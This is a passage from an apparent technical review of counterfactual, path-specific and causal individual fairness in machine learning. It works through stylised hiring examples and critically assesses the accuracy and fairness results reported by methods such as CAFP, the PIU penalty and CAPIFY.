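| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

RMSE was about 5 per cent higher for Fair Add and 6 per cent higher for Fair K than for the Full model. Kusner and colleagues describe this as a small sacrifice, but it looks larger given how little the Full model could predict. Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, repeated the comparison 100 times with linear regression. The Full model had an RMSE of 0.870 and explained 12 per cent of the variation in grades. Two counterfactually fair predictors, based on different causal models, had RMSEs of 0.906 and 0.914 and explained 4.8 and 3.0 per cent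 of the variation, less than half as much as the Full model.

These results imply that predicting the average grade for every student would give an RMSE of about 0.93. If grades varied as much in the original test set, Fair K was barely more accurate than that.

Kusner and colleagues also checked whether the first two predictors in the table were unfair. They used the model with hidden knowledge to generate students with their actual and counterfactual race or sex, then compared the predicted grades. They assumed that this model was true, so the results depend on its accuracy. Changing race shifted the predictions of both the Full and the Unaware model, though less for the Unaware one. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex had very little effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model.

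The choice of causal model can also determine whether a fair predictor is useful. On the COMPAS reoffending data, Duong and colleagues found that logistic regression on all features had a balanced accuracy of 0.660. A counterfactually fair version reached 0.623 under one causal model and 0.500 under another, which is no better than guessing.

Their own method needs no causal model and did better, with an RMSE of 0.900 on the law-school data and a balanced accuracy of 0.668 on COMPAS. It trains a summary of the features so that adding race and sex to the summary doesn't improve the prediction. But the test score in the hiring example already meets this requirement, since A doesn't improve the prediction once the employer knows the score. The method could therefore use X as its summary, even though X differs by 2 points between twins. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a predictor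 can be counterfactually fair with little loss of accuracy.

A better way to recover some accuracy is to keep more of the information in the features. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) assume that a student's ability can be worked out from the data, but that random influences, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, also affect the features. A student's counterfactual twin has the same ability, but the random influences are drawn again. Fairness then requires predictions for students of equal ability to have the same distribution in each group.

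Their method adjusts the predictions of an existing model. It ranks each student against others of the same group and ability, then averages the groups' predictions at that rank. In the hiring example, the score involves no luck, so the method averages the accurate predictions for people with skill U, which are U and U + 2, to get U + 1.

On the law-school data, restricted to Black and White students, Generali Lince and colleagues' method raised RMSE by 5.4 per cent over the unadjusted model and left 0.9 per cent of the original unfairness. Fair K raised RMSE by 8.6 per cent and left 0.15 per cent of the unfairness. When the researchers estimated ability with a neural network instead, both methods raised RMSE by less than 0.4 per cent, but 20 per cent of the unfairness remained under their method and 40 per cent under Fair K. Most of the overall gap between the races also remained, which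 suggests that the network's estimate of ability still contained information about race.

### Flipping the recorded attribute

Some recent work, including the review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues, uses "counterfactual" to mean a record in which only the value of A has changed.

In the hiring example, a test that flips A gives the wrong result for both predictors. The predictor X passes even though it is counterfactually unfair, because the flip leaves the score unchanged. The counterfactually fair predictor, X − 2A + 1, fails because its prediction for the applicant with a score of 3 changes from 2 to 4.

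Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, turn flipping into a method for correcting a trained classifier. For a person with features x, their method (short for Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions) asks the classifier f for a prediction with each value of A and takes the average:

½ × (f(x, 0) + f(x, 1))

Averaging the two predictions requires no retraining and no knowledge of the person's actual A. It changes each prediction by half the difference that flipping A makes, so a classifier that ignores A is unchanged. Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that their use of "counterfactual" is "purely operational" and assumes no causal model. They prove that the averaged predictions are independent of A if the features are independent of A, but note that their datasets don't meet this condition.

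They tested CAFP with three kinds of classifier on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a dataset on credit risk. For logistic regression, the results were:

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy, before → after | Gap between groups in rate of positive predictions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 84.6% → 84.3% | 18.7 → 11.6 points |
| COMPAS | Race | 66.6% → 66.5% | 23.6 → 16.3 points |
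| German Credit | Age | 74.2% → 73.8% | 10.7 → 5.1 points |

Accuracy never fell by much more than 0.6 points with any classifier, but the gaps didn't always shrink much. For a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on Adult, the gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. CAFP removes the direct use of A but not the influence A has through other features, such as marital status. It loses little accuracy because it requires much less than counterfactual fairness does.

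CAFP can even make a fair predictor unfair. Applied to X − 2A + 1, it averages X + 1 and X − 1 to get X, which raises the gap between twins from 0 to 2. Arévalo and Oliva also state a theorem that the remaining difference in error rates between groups is at most half the average effect of flipping A. This can't hold in general, because the bound is zero for any classifier that ignores A, and such a classifier can still have different error rates in the two groups because their other features differ.

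Flipping is appropriate for testing whether a decision-maker uses A directly. Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments that randomise the names on job applications as interventions on how an employer perceives an applicant's race. The rest of the application should stay the same, since the employer's perception could not have affected the applicant's schooling or earlier jobs.

### Penalising differences between twins

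A modeller can generate a twin for each person in the data and add a penalty, weighted by λ, for differences between the person's prediction and the twin's, instead of restricting the inputs.

*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) uses neural networks in place of hand-written equations. One network generates a person's features from A and a random background term. Another infers that term for a given person, which is the abduction step. Running the first network again with the inferred term and a different A produces the person's twin.

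In their causal graph nothing influences A, so if everyone's A were set to a′, the twins should have the same distribution as the people who actually have A = a′. They add a term to the loss that pushes the networks towards this.

Their fairness penalty is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the predictions for a person and those for the person's twins. Earlier penalties often compared only averages. Because the background term is uncertain, each person has a range of possible twins, and two sets of predictions can have the same average but very different spreads. Counterfactual fairness forbids such a difference, but a penalty on averages would miss it.

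Kher and colleagues note that as λ grows without limit, a constant prediction is enough to bring the penalty to zero. But a constant isn't necessarily the most accurate prediction with zero penalty. In the hiring example, U + 1 also has zero penalty and is more accurate than any constant.

They tested the penalty on a synthetic insurance dataset of 5,000 people and on the Crime dataset, with 1,794 communities for training and 200 for testing. They trained the predictor three to five times for each of several values of λ, plotted prediction quality against counterfactual fairness, and fitted a straight line to the points. They did the same with an earlier penalty, which compares averages, using the same generated twins. Fairer models predicted less well, but the new penalty had the better trade-off, as measured by the area under its line.

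This is limited evidence about how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer. The comparison rests on fitted lines in a single figure, with no table of accuracies, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost for a given gain in fairness. Kher and colleagues also scored fairness with their own measure, which their penalty is designed to minimise, and this favours their penalty over the earlier one. Because both penalties used the same twins, the comparison doesn't test whether the twins were right.

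*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) reports a similar effect of λ in insurance. Its penalty acts on the model's attention weights, which control how features combine. Small values of λ had little effect, and larger ones improved counterfactual fairness. The paper suggests that regulators could require a high λ for setting prices and a lower one for tasks such as retaining customers. However, the fairness that a given λ achieves varies with the model and the data, so regulators would do better to limit the measured gap between twins.

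Such a limit would still depend on how the twins were generated. In the hiring example, the rival equations X = 2 + U and X = 2 − U for applicants with A = 1 produce different twins, yet both pass the population check that Kher and colleagues use. They also offer an optional term that favours twins close to the original person, which would select the first equation, but the data provide no evidence for this preference for small changes.

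## Path-specific fairness: allowing some effects of the sensitive attribute

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of A on a prediction as unfair, which goes too far for some jobs. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hiring for physically demanding work. Sex affects strength, which the work requires, so an employer who rejects applicants for lack of strength will reject more women than men. If the employer had to remove the whole gap, it might turn down a man in favour of a much weaker woman, and its predictions of who can do the job would get much worse.

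Path-specific fairness requires only that A have no effect on the prediction along the causal paths judged unfair. If the employer judges the path through strength to be fair, strength is an admissible attribute, a feature that may influence the decision even though A affects it. Similarly, US employment law allows a defense of business necessity, under which an employer may keep a requirement that excludes more women than men if the employer can show that the requirement is necessary for the job.

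In the test-score example, the employer's mean squared error is 1 if it may count both of the points that come with A = 1, and 2 if it may count neither. Suppose that one point comes from training open to everyone and the other from a course that admitted only one group, and the employer may count only the first. Its best predictor is then X − A + 1/2, with an error of 1.25. A fairness penalty with λ = 1/4 led to the same predictor earlier, but only as a compromise with accuracy, whereas path-specific fairness gives the employer a reason to remove one point and keep the other.

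### Changing A along some paths only

In the physical-work example, the employer knows each applicant's sex A (0 for women and 1 for men), qualifications Q, number of children D and strength M. Chikahara and colleagues treat two paths as unfair: the direct path from sex to the prediction, and the path through children, since it is discriminatory to reject women because they might have children. The path through strength is fair. They illustrate the calculation with these equations:

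- D = A + U_D × Q
- M = 3A + 0.5Q + U_M

The coefficients are arbitrary, and even give men more children than otherwise identical women. Suppose a woman has Q = 2, two children and a strength of 2. Abduction gives U_D = 1 and U_M = 1, so with A = 1 she would have had three children and a strength of 5. Suppose also that the employer hires anyone for whom 5A + Q + D + M is at least 10.

| What changes | A | Q | D | M | Total | Decision |
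|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Reject |
| A, along the unfair paths only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Hire |
| A, along every path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 | Hire |

The middle row is a nested counterfactual. It combines A = 1 with the strength she would have with A = 0. Writing D(a) and M(a) for the values that D and M would take if A were a, the path-specific effect is

Ŷ(1, D(1), M(0)) − Ŷ(0, D(0), M(0))

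with qualifications unchanged. Of the nine points that separate her from her counterfactual twin, six come through the unfair paths and three through strength. The six points are enough to change the decision, so the rule is unfair to her.

The verdict can depend on which level of strength stays fixed. With a cut-off of 8, changing A along the unfair paths would still turn her rejection into an offer. But if her strength stayed at 5, the level she would have with A = 1, her total would be 9 with A = 0 along the unfair paths and 15 with A = 1, so she would get an offer either way.

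The employer could avoid these calculations by ignoring both sex and number of children. Chikahara and colleagues warn that this wastes information if the number of children barely depends on sex and mostly reflects something useful for the job (they suggest communication skills).

### Why an average of zero is not enough

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) limits the average path-specific effect across the population. For a yes-or-no hiring decision, this effect is the difference between the hiring rate with A set to 1 along the unfair paths and the rate with A set to 0 throughout. We can estimate both rates from the data without specifying the equations, if the causal graph is right.

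Opposite effects on individuals can cancel out under this limit, an objection Kusner and colleagues raised against population-level standards. Suppose that among 100 applicants, changing A along the unfair paths turns 20 rejections into offers and 20 offers into rejections. The hiring rate stays the same, but the decision depends unfairly on sex for 40 people. Averaging the absolute values of the individual effects would reveal this, but it requires knowing both decisions for each person.

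*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) corrects each person's features instead. According to Chikahara and colleagues, the method learns a model of every variable and replaces the features on the unfair paths with the values they would have had if A were 0. Other features stay as they are. For example, the employer's rule gives 15 to a man with Q = 2, three children and a strength of 5. After the correction changes his values to A = 0 and two children, he gets 9. The woman still gets 6, and the remaining three-point difference is due to strength.

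To find the corrected number of children, Chiappa's method assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus a noise term. Under this assumption, sex shifts the number of children by the same amount for everyone with the same qualifications, so subtracting that amount from the number in a man's record gives his counterfactual number. Chikahara and colleagues object that many real processes do not satisfy this assumption.

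### The probability of individual unfairness

Chikahara and colleagues wanted a guarantee for individuals that did not depend on the form of the equations. They define the probability of individual unfairness (PIU) as the probability that a person's decision changes when A changes along the unfair paths. In the example with 100 applicants, the PIU is 0.4 although the average effect is zero.

Nobody can compute the PIU from data alone, because each person's record shows the number of children under only one value of A. We can use the data to estimate how often each of the two decisions is positive, but not how often they differ for the same person. If each decision is positive for half of people, the PIU could be anything from 0 to 1.

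The two rates do limit the PIU from above:

PIU ≤ 2 × [α(1 − β) + β(1 − α)]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the two decisions would differ if they were independent. The proof is short:

1. A person whose decision changes goes either from no to yes or from yes to no. The first group can be no larger than β or 1 − α, and the second no larger than α or 1 − β.
2. Take the case where α ≤ β ≤ 1 − α. The PIU is then at most α + β. The other cases follow by symmetry.
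3. The right side of the inequality exceeds α + β by α + β − 4αβ, which equals (α + β) − (α + β)² + (α − β)². This cannot be negative, because α + β is at most 1.

The training penalty is the expression in square brackets, weighted by λ. To estimate α, Chikahara and colleagues average the classifier's decisions for women, with weights that correct for differences in qualifications. To estimate β, they average the decisions for men, with weights that make the men's distribution of strength match that of women with similar records.

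This avoids any assumption about the form of the equations or the noise, but several other assumptions remain:

- The causal graph is correct.
- No unrecorded factor influences both A and the other variables, or several of the features and the outcome. An extension relaxes this in some cases by using upper and lower limits on α and β.
- No variable passes on A's effect along both a fair and an unfair path, since it would then need two values at once.
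- Both sexes occur at every combination of features.

Their own hiring simulation violates the last condition. Among applicants with Q = 2, the women's strength is at most 2.4 and the men's is at least 3.08, so the data contain no men with strength in the women's range.

A more serious problem is that the penalty also applies to fair classifiers. Suppose sex has no effect on qualifications, and an employer hires the better-qualified half of applicants and ignores everything else. The PIU is then 0, but α and β are both 1/2 and the upper bound is 1. The penalty reaches zero only if both rates are 0 or both are 1, so every woman gets the same decision. Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too severe, but argue from their experiments that it reduces accuracy only slightly.

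### What the penalty cost in accuracy

They tested the method on simulated hiring data, German Credit and Adult. For German Credit, they treated the direct path from sex and the path through savings and other financial information as unfair, but allowed the path through the size and length of the loan. For Adult, they treated the direct path and every path through marital status as unfair, and allowed sex to affect predicted income only through education and occupation.

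Chikahara, in *Causal Inference for Scientific Discoveries and Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, repeated the experiments 20 times. The table shows the averages for neural networks. The last row shows the result of always predicting the more common outcome.

| Method | Simulated hiring, accuracy | German Credit, accuracy | Adult, accuracy | German Credit, AUC | Adult, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
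| No fairness constraint | 88.0% | 77.1% | 83.2% | 0.722 | 0.801 |
| Nabi and Shpitser | 84.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.673 | 0.702 |
| PIU penalty | 80.1% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 0.638 | 0.618 |
| Chiappa | 75.3% | 75.1% | 74.2% | 0.592 | 0.642 |
| Dropping features on unfair paths | 76.6% | 71.1% | 74.8% | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 53% | 70% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On Adult, the penalised classifier is barely more accurate than one that predicts a low income for everybody, so it is hard to accept Chikahara and colleagues' description of the loss of accuracy as slight. Measured by AUC, the classifier still ranks people somewhat better than chance, but it has lost about three-fifths of the unconstrained model's advantage. One would expect this from a penalty that pushes towards giving everyone the same decision.

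The fairness results are most informative for the simulated data, where the true equations are known. Penalizing the probability of individual unfairness (PIU) brought both the PIU and the average unfair effect close to zero. Nabi and Shpitser's method removed the average unfair effect but left unfair effects on many individuals. In a separate check, penalizing the upper bound on the PIU gave a PIU of 5.0 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent when the penalty used the true PIU.

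Chiappa's method left unfair effects that varied widely between simulated applicants. Chikahara and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's noise, which multiplies qualifications instead of adding to them. This explanation is doubtful. Sex adds exactly one child for every simulated applicant, so subtraction would still give the right counterfactual. In another simulation, with additive noise, Chiappa's method and theirs were equally accurate (72.5 per cent, against 80.0 per cent with no constraint), and both made the PIU small.

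Nobody knows the true equations for German Credit and Adult, so Chikahara and colleagues could report only the average effect and the upper bound on the PIU. The bound was high for Nabi and Shpitser's method, so Chikahara and colleagues conclude that its predictions may be unfair to individuals. But the high bound is very weak evidence of unfairness, because a classifier that predicts a high income for a quarter of people, the true share in Adult, has a bound of 0.75 even if A has no effect on its predictions.

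### Penalising only the direct effect

A simpler approach is to treat only the direct effect of A as unfair. Leaving A out of the inputs prevents it from directly affecting the prediction, but a model can still learn A's direct effect on the outcome through other features. Suppose that supervisors in the test-score example add an undeserved point to the performance rating of everyone with A = 1. A regression of the ratings on the score alone then has a slope of 1.25 instead of 1, because a high score also indicates that A = 1. This widens the predicted gap between twins from 2 to 2.5, even though A is not an input.

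Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, add a penalty meant to stop a model from learning this effect. They measure the effect as the difference in expected outcome between people with A = 1 and A = 0 who have the same features, known as the controlled direct effect. In the example, this difference is one point. They train the model on a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the penalty.

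The method groups people by propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with given features has A = 1, because estimating the effect separately for every combination of features would be slow. It needs A during training but not afterwards, which is useful for a lender that cannot ask applicants about their race. The paper reports less unfairness, with small reductions in performance, for logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on synthetic data, Adult and a private credit-risk dataset.

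The penalty does not apply to effects that pass through the model's features. In the stylised Berkeley admissions model, sex affects admission only through choice of department, so the 14-point gap between men and women would remain. Di Stefano and colleagues therefore require the features to be relevant to the task and not to be measures of a sensitive attribute themselves. For a lender concerned about race, income would normally meet both requirements.

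An effect that passes through a variable outside the model counts as direct. The employer in the physical-work example could therefore treat the path through children as unfair by leaving the number of children out of the features. So the choice of features also determines which paths count as fair, even if the modeller never draws a graph.

### Letting a policy choose the paths

Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of paths from the training method in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*. They consider organisations that train a model together without pooling their records, for example a bank with account histories, an employer with income records and a credit bureau with risk indicators, all for the same people. A declared policy sorts the features into those that A does not affect, mediators that may respond to A, and proxies that must not carry its influence.

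Nobody in this setting has a full causal graph, so a statistical test helps sort features into categories. Each organisation receives a summary of the sensitive attribute A, with enough random noise to protect individuals. For each feature, it checks whether the summary improves predictions made from its other features. If it does, the feature is a candidate for review. The test cannot establish that A causes the feature, and people still decide which category it belongs in.

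Training then enforces what Wasif and colleagues call selective counterfactual consistency. For each person, the method generates a record with a different value of A, in which only the permitted mediators change, and penalises any change in the prediction. Across three datasets on credit, healthcare and criminal justice, it reduced the rate of flipped decisions by up to 98 per cent relative to strong baselines, with equal or better accuracy.

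Despite its name, this differs from path-specific fairness. A path-specific counterfactual holds permitted mediators fixed so that their effects do not count as unfair. Wasif and colleagues change those mediators and penalise the model for responding. In the physical-work example, their method would raise the woman's strength from 2 to 5 and discourage the model from changing its decision, although the policy allows strength to count. They aim for decisions that stay stable when permitted mediators change, and do not claim to remove every effect that passes through mediators. A low flip rate therefore cannot show that a model has kept the permitted effects and removed the others.

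### Who decides which paths are fair?

Loftus and colleagues complained that a fair distance merely replaces the problem of defining fairness, and the same complaint can be made about fair paths. In the Adult experiments, sex is allowed to affect predicted income through occupation, but someone who thinks discrimination shapes which occupations women enter would call that path unfair too. Even the path through strength is disputable if lifting equipment would let weaker applicants do the job. An employer who declares every indirect path fair can satisfy the definition just by ignoring A.

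Defenders reply that under this definition the employer must at least state which paths it allows, so that others can challenge the choice. A critic can accept that strength matters and still object to the path through children. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute separates the paths to attribute unfairness to particular actors, such as a school that discriminated long before the employer saw an application. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) also attributes a separate loss of accuracy to each path, so both sides can see how much accuracy is at stake.

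The reply works only if the institution states which paths it allows before anyone accuses it of discrimination. Otherwise, it can always claim afterwards that the model was relying on education or some other acceptable feature. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that institutions publish their causal graph, with each path marked as allowed or disallowed, before deploying a model. A signed record then ties every decision to that version of the graph. An auditor calculates the share of people whose decision would change if A changed along the disallowed paths alone.

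In a test on simulated credit applicants, the measured harm was zero when sex affected decisions only through allowed paths, even though the model approved 32.1 per cent of men and 25.5 per cent of women. Comparing approval rates would have flagged that gap without showing where it came from.

The two experts who drew up the graph scored 0.81 for agreement on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are allowed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Supervisory guidance and earlier research settled their disagreements. People with opposing interests would probably agree less.

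Kareem and Çeliktaş also show how an institution could exploit the system. In a version of the simulation with direct discrimination by sex, the measured harm was 0.430 with the correct graph but 0.012 when they left out the arrow from sex to the decision, because an audit cannot count an effect along a missing arrow. Publishing the graph therefore opens the choice to challenge only if outsiders can also get the data they need to dispute the missing arrows.

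## Similarity as distance within a causal model

Counterfactual fairness compares each person only with their own twins, so it allows any difference in treatment between two different people. Suppose the employer in the hiring example hires everyone whose skill, U, is above 0. An applicant and her twin have the same skill and always get the same decision, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But it rejects an applicant with U = −0.01 and hires one with U = 0.01.

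The Lipschitz condition forbids such a jump because it limits the gap between two people's outcomes to the distance between the people. But a distance between recorded features can hide A's effects. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the condition and computes the distance from a causal model.

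### Computing the distance

The construction has four steps:

1. Map each person to their background terms, together with their value of A. In the hiring example, an applicant with score X becomes the pair (A, U), where U = X − 2A.
2. Count differences in A as zero distance.
3. Choose a distance for each of the other background terms and combine them, for example by taking the square root of the sum of squares.
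4. Use the result as the distance between the original people.

The table compares this causal distance with the difference in test scores for two pairs of applicants.

| Pair of applicants | Their skills | Difference in scores | Causal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A = 0, X = 1) and (A = 1, X = 3) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (A = 0, X = 1) and (A = 1, X = 1) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 |

Earlier, the employer got the same distances by subtracting 2 from the score of everyone with A = 1. The general construction also works when A affects many features, some of which affect each other.

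*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) gives an example with gender (G), education (E) and income (I), where E = G + U_E and I = G + 2E + U_I. Take a man (G = 1) with E = 1 and I = 1. If his talent for education, U_E, rises by 0.05, his education rises by 0.05 and his income by 0.10. Adding the differences in education and income gives a distance of 0.15 between him before and after the change, while the causal distance is 0.05. His female twin, who has the same U_E and U_I, has E = 0 and I = −2. She is 4 away from him when the same differences are added, but the causal distance between them is 0.

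Step 1 keeps the sensitive attribute A rather than its background term, because A may have causes of its own. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) describes a model in which a variable V is −1 or 1 and A is either 0 or equal to V. Someone with V = 1 has a twin with A = −1, but no setting of the background terms produces both values, so a distance based on background terms alone could not be calculated for this twin.

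The 2024 paper also proves that there is little freedom in constructing the distance. Suppose that a distance is zero between twins, changes continuously with the other background terms and obeys the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Because the distance between twins is zero, replacing a person with their twin cannot change the distance to anybody else. We can therefore give any two people the same value of A without changing the distance between them, so this distance can depend only on their other background terms.

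The proof does not determine how much each term should count, so somebody still has to decide how large a difference in talent for education is equivalent to a given difference in talent for earning. The overall scale matters too, because doubling every distance doubles the gaps in treatment that the condition permits. Loftus and colleagues' complaint about choosing a fair distance therefore still applies, although the choice no longer includes how to correct for A.

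### CAPI fairness

Ehyaei and colleagues define CAPI fairness (individual fairness based on causal adversarial perturbations) as the Lipschitz condition with the causal distance. These perturbations are changes that move a person only a small causal distance. CAPI fairness implies counterfactual fairness because counterfactual twins are at distance 0, so the condition requires them to have the same outcome.

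The converse fails because a counterfactually fair rule can still treat similar people very differently. Under the rule that hires everyone with U above 0, the two applicants on either side of the cut-off are 0.02 apart, but their chances of being hired differ by 1. The paper's own counterexample is a model in which A affects nothing. Its classifier ignores A and approves people whose two features add up to more than 5, so it is counterfactually fair, but it still gives different decisions to similar people on either side of the cut-off.

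CAPI fairness causes no further loss of accuracy when the employer predicts job performance as a number. The best counterfactually fair predictor, U + 1, changes by exactly as much as skill does, so it already satisfies the condition. But CAPI fairness can reduce accuracy when the decision is yes or no. Suppose skill is normally distributed and the employer wants to hire exactly the applicants with U above 0. The best rule that satisfies the condition raises the chance of being hired steadily from 0 at U = −0.5 to 1 at U = 0.5. Under this rule, the two applicants near the cut-off have chances of 49 and 51 per cent, but the employer makes the wrong decision for about 10 per cent of all applicants.

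Most classifiers use a cut-off, so they violate CAPI fairness somewhere. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore measure the "unfair area", the share of people whose decision differs from that of somebody within a causal distance Δ. At Δ = 0, it is the share whose decision differs from a twin's.

If the employer hires everyone with a score above 1, twins get different decisions whenever skill is between −1 and 1, which is true of 68 per cent of applicants. At Δ = 0.05 the figure rises to 71 per cent. If the employer instead hires everyone with U above 0, the figure is 0 per cent for twins and 4 per cent at Δ = 0.05. The measure is always 0 for a classifier that gives everyone the same decision, so it is of little use without the classifier's accuracy.

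For an existing classifier, Ehyaei and colleagues propose changing some decisions after training, by accepting rejected people whose twins would have been accepted. With a cut-off at a score of 1, this means hiring everyone with skill above −1, which raises the share hired from 50 to 84 per cent. Changing acceptances to rejections instead would also remove the differences between twins, but only 16 per cent would be hired. After either correction, near neighbours on opposite sides of the new cut-off still get different decisions.

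The paper also infers that a counterfactually fair linear classifier can use only features that are not descendants of A. This is too strong, because a classifier based on X − 2A uses the test score and still treats twins alike.

### Training with CAPIFY

One way to train a classifier for CAPI fairness is to find the worst-predicted person within distance Δ of each person in the data and train on those cases. Ehyaei and colleagues tried this and got poor results. On one simulated dataset, the unfair area at Δ = 0.05 was 90 per cent, compared with 44 per cent after ordinary training.

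Their main method, CAPIFY, avoids the search. When Δ is small, everyone within Δ of a person is also close to one of that person's twins, so the worst loss nearby cannot be much higher than the worst loss among the twins. CAPIFY adds three terms to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight:

- the largest loss among the person's twins, measured against the person's actual outcome;
- the steepness of the loss, meaning how fast it changes when the continuous features change slightly;
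- the furthest that the loss departs from a straight line within Δ.

If a classifier already treats twins alike, the twin term merely counts the ordinary loss again. The other two terms favour smooth predictions.

The experiments used six datasets and 100 random seeds. For Adult and COMPAS, sex was the sensitive attribute, and the causal model was based on a graph from Nabi and Shpitser. The Loan dataset came from invented equations for seven variables, including gender, education and income. Of the three fully simulated datasets, one used linear equations, one used non-linear equations, and one had a sensitive attribute that didn't affect any other variable.

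The table compares CAPIFY with ordinary training and with a method that has only the smoothness terms, applied to changes in the recorded features.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: smoothness only | Accuracy: CAPIFY | Differs from twin: ordinary | Differs from twin: smoothness only | Differs from twin: CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 76% | 78% | 18% | 19% | 3% |
| COMPAS | 68% | 62% | 63% | 17% | 32% | 1% |
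| Loan | 85% | 69% | 70% | 35% | 26% | 22% |
| Linear | 68% | 64% | 62% | 43% | 31% | 15% |
| Non-linear | 71% | 44% | 45% | 54% | 39% | 36% |
| A affects nothing | 72% | 69% | 72% | 2% | 20% | 0% |

Including near neighbours changed the results little. At Δ = 0.05, CAPIFY reduced the unfair area from 21 to 7 per cent on Adult and from 21 to 6 per cent on COMPAS.

Ehyaei and colleagues describe accuracy as slightly lower than with ordinary training. That description fits Adult, but accuracy fell by 15 points on Loan and by 26 points on the non-linear data. An accuracy of 45 per cent is worse than always predicting the more common outcome, which is right at least half the time.

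Much of this loss probably came from smoothing rather than from treating twins alike, because the method with only the smoothness terms lost about as much accuracy on most datasets. On Adult and COMPAS, adding the twin term nearly eliminated differences between twins without reducing accuracy further. Ehyaei and colleagues set every penalty weight to 1 to make the methods comparable, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy smaller weights would have preserved.

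The linear dataset allows a more exact check, because its equations are known:

- X₁ = 2A + U₁
- X₂ = A − X₁ + U₂
- the chance of a positive outcome is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of X₁ + X₂, which equals A + U₂

The best possible classifier is about 70 per cent accurate. The best classifier that treats twins alike predicts a positive outcome when U₂ is above −0.5. It is about 68 per cent accurate, and its unfair area at Δ = 0.05 is under 4 per cent. CAPIFY had the same equations but reached only 62 per cent accuracy, with an unfair area of 19 per cent. So its loss of 6 points is much larger than fairness requires here.

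A comparison with Kusner and colleagues' approach of predicting from background terms would have revealed this gap. But Ehyaei and colleagues compared CAPIFY only with ordinary training, their own methods, and methods designed for robustness or for recourse (helping rejected people obtain a better decision). They also acknowledge that a penalty does not guarantee that the trained classifier is individually fair.

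### Learning the distance from labelled pairs

CAPIFY needs the causal equations to compute twins, and the 2024 paper shows that data alone cannot replace them. It gives two models that predict the same results for every observation and experiment but give one person different twins. The twin's third feature is 0 in one model and N in the other, where N can be any positive number. Likewise, the alternative equations X = 2 + U and X = 2 − U in the hiring example put different people at distance 0 from the applicant with a score of 3.

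Ehyaei and colleagues train a neural network on pairs of people whose similarity someone has judged. The network maps each person to a point, and the distance between two points is the estimated causal distance. They tried three kinds of label: the exact distance between two people, whether two people are within Δ of each other, and which of two people is closer to a third.

They then tested how often each network correctly classified two people as within Δ of each other or not, using Adult with Δ = 0.1. The network trained on exact distances was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the one trained on close-or-not labels and 62 per cent for the one trained on comparisons among three people. Knowing the number of background terms in advance also helped. With exact distances, average accuracy was 98 per cent when the researchers knew this number and how to measure distance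 between the terms, and 88 per cent when they knew neither.

In the paper's charts, ECAPIFY, a version of CAPIFY that uses the learned distance, reduced the unfair area about as much as CAPIFY did. Ehyaei and colleagues say this approach works without a causal model. The network itself does not use one, but they generated all its training labels from an assumed causal model because they could find no suitable dataset of real judgements.

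Human judges would find it difficult to say how similar a woman with a score of 3 is to a man with a score of 1, because they would have to estimate how much of her score is due to her sex. If judges share a mistaken belief about that, the network will learn it. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover a causal distance from correct labels, but they do not show that anyone can supply those labels.

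### Wasserstein robust training

Like SenSR, the method in the 2025 paper trains for the worst case among populations close to the training data, but it measures closeness by causal distance. The average distance that people move can be at most δ. Replacing a person with their twin counts as zero distance, and no one's outcome may change. "Wasserstein" refers to this way of comparing populations.

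Searching through all these populations would be impossible, but Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to one calculation for each person. For linear causal models, linear predictors and many common losses, the result is a simple formula. With absolute error as the loss, it is

worst-case loss = average of the largest loss among each person's twins + δ × size of the weights on the background terms

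In the hiring example, let the noise in job performance be normally distributed. Each predictor below gives skill a weight of 1, so the last term is δ.

| Predictor | Average absolute error | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 2.17 + δ |
| U + 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 + δ |

Ordinary training favors X, while robust training favors U + 1 for every value of δ, including 0, because moving someone to their twin uses none of the budget. The budget controls how strongly training discourages reliance on skill, so an employer could not use it to choose a compromise between accuracy and equal treatment of twins.

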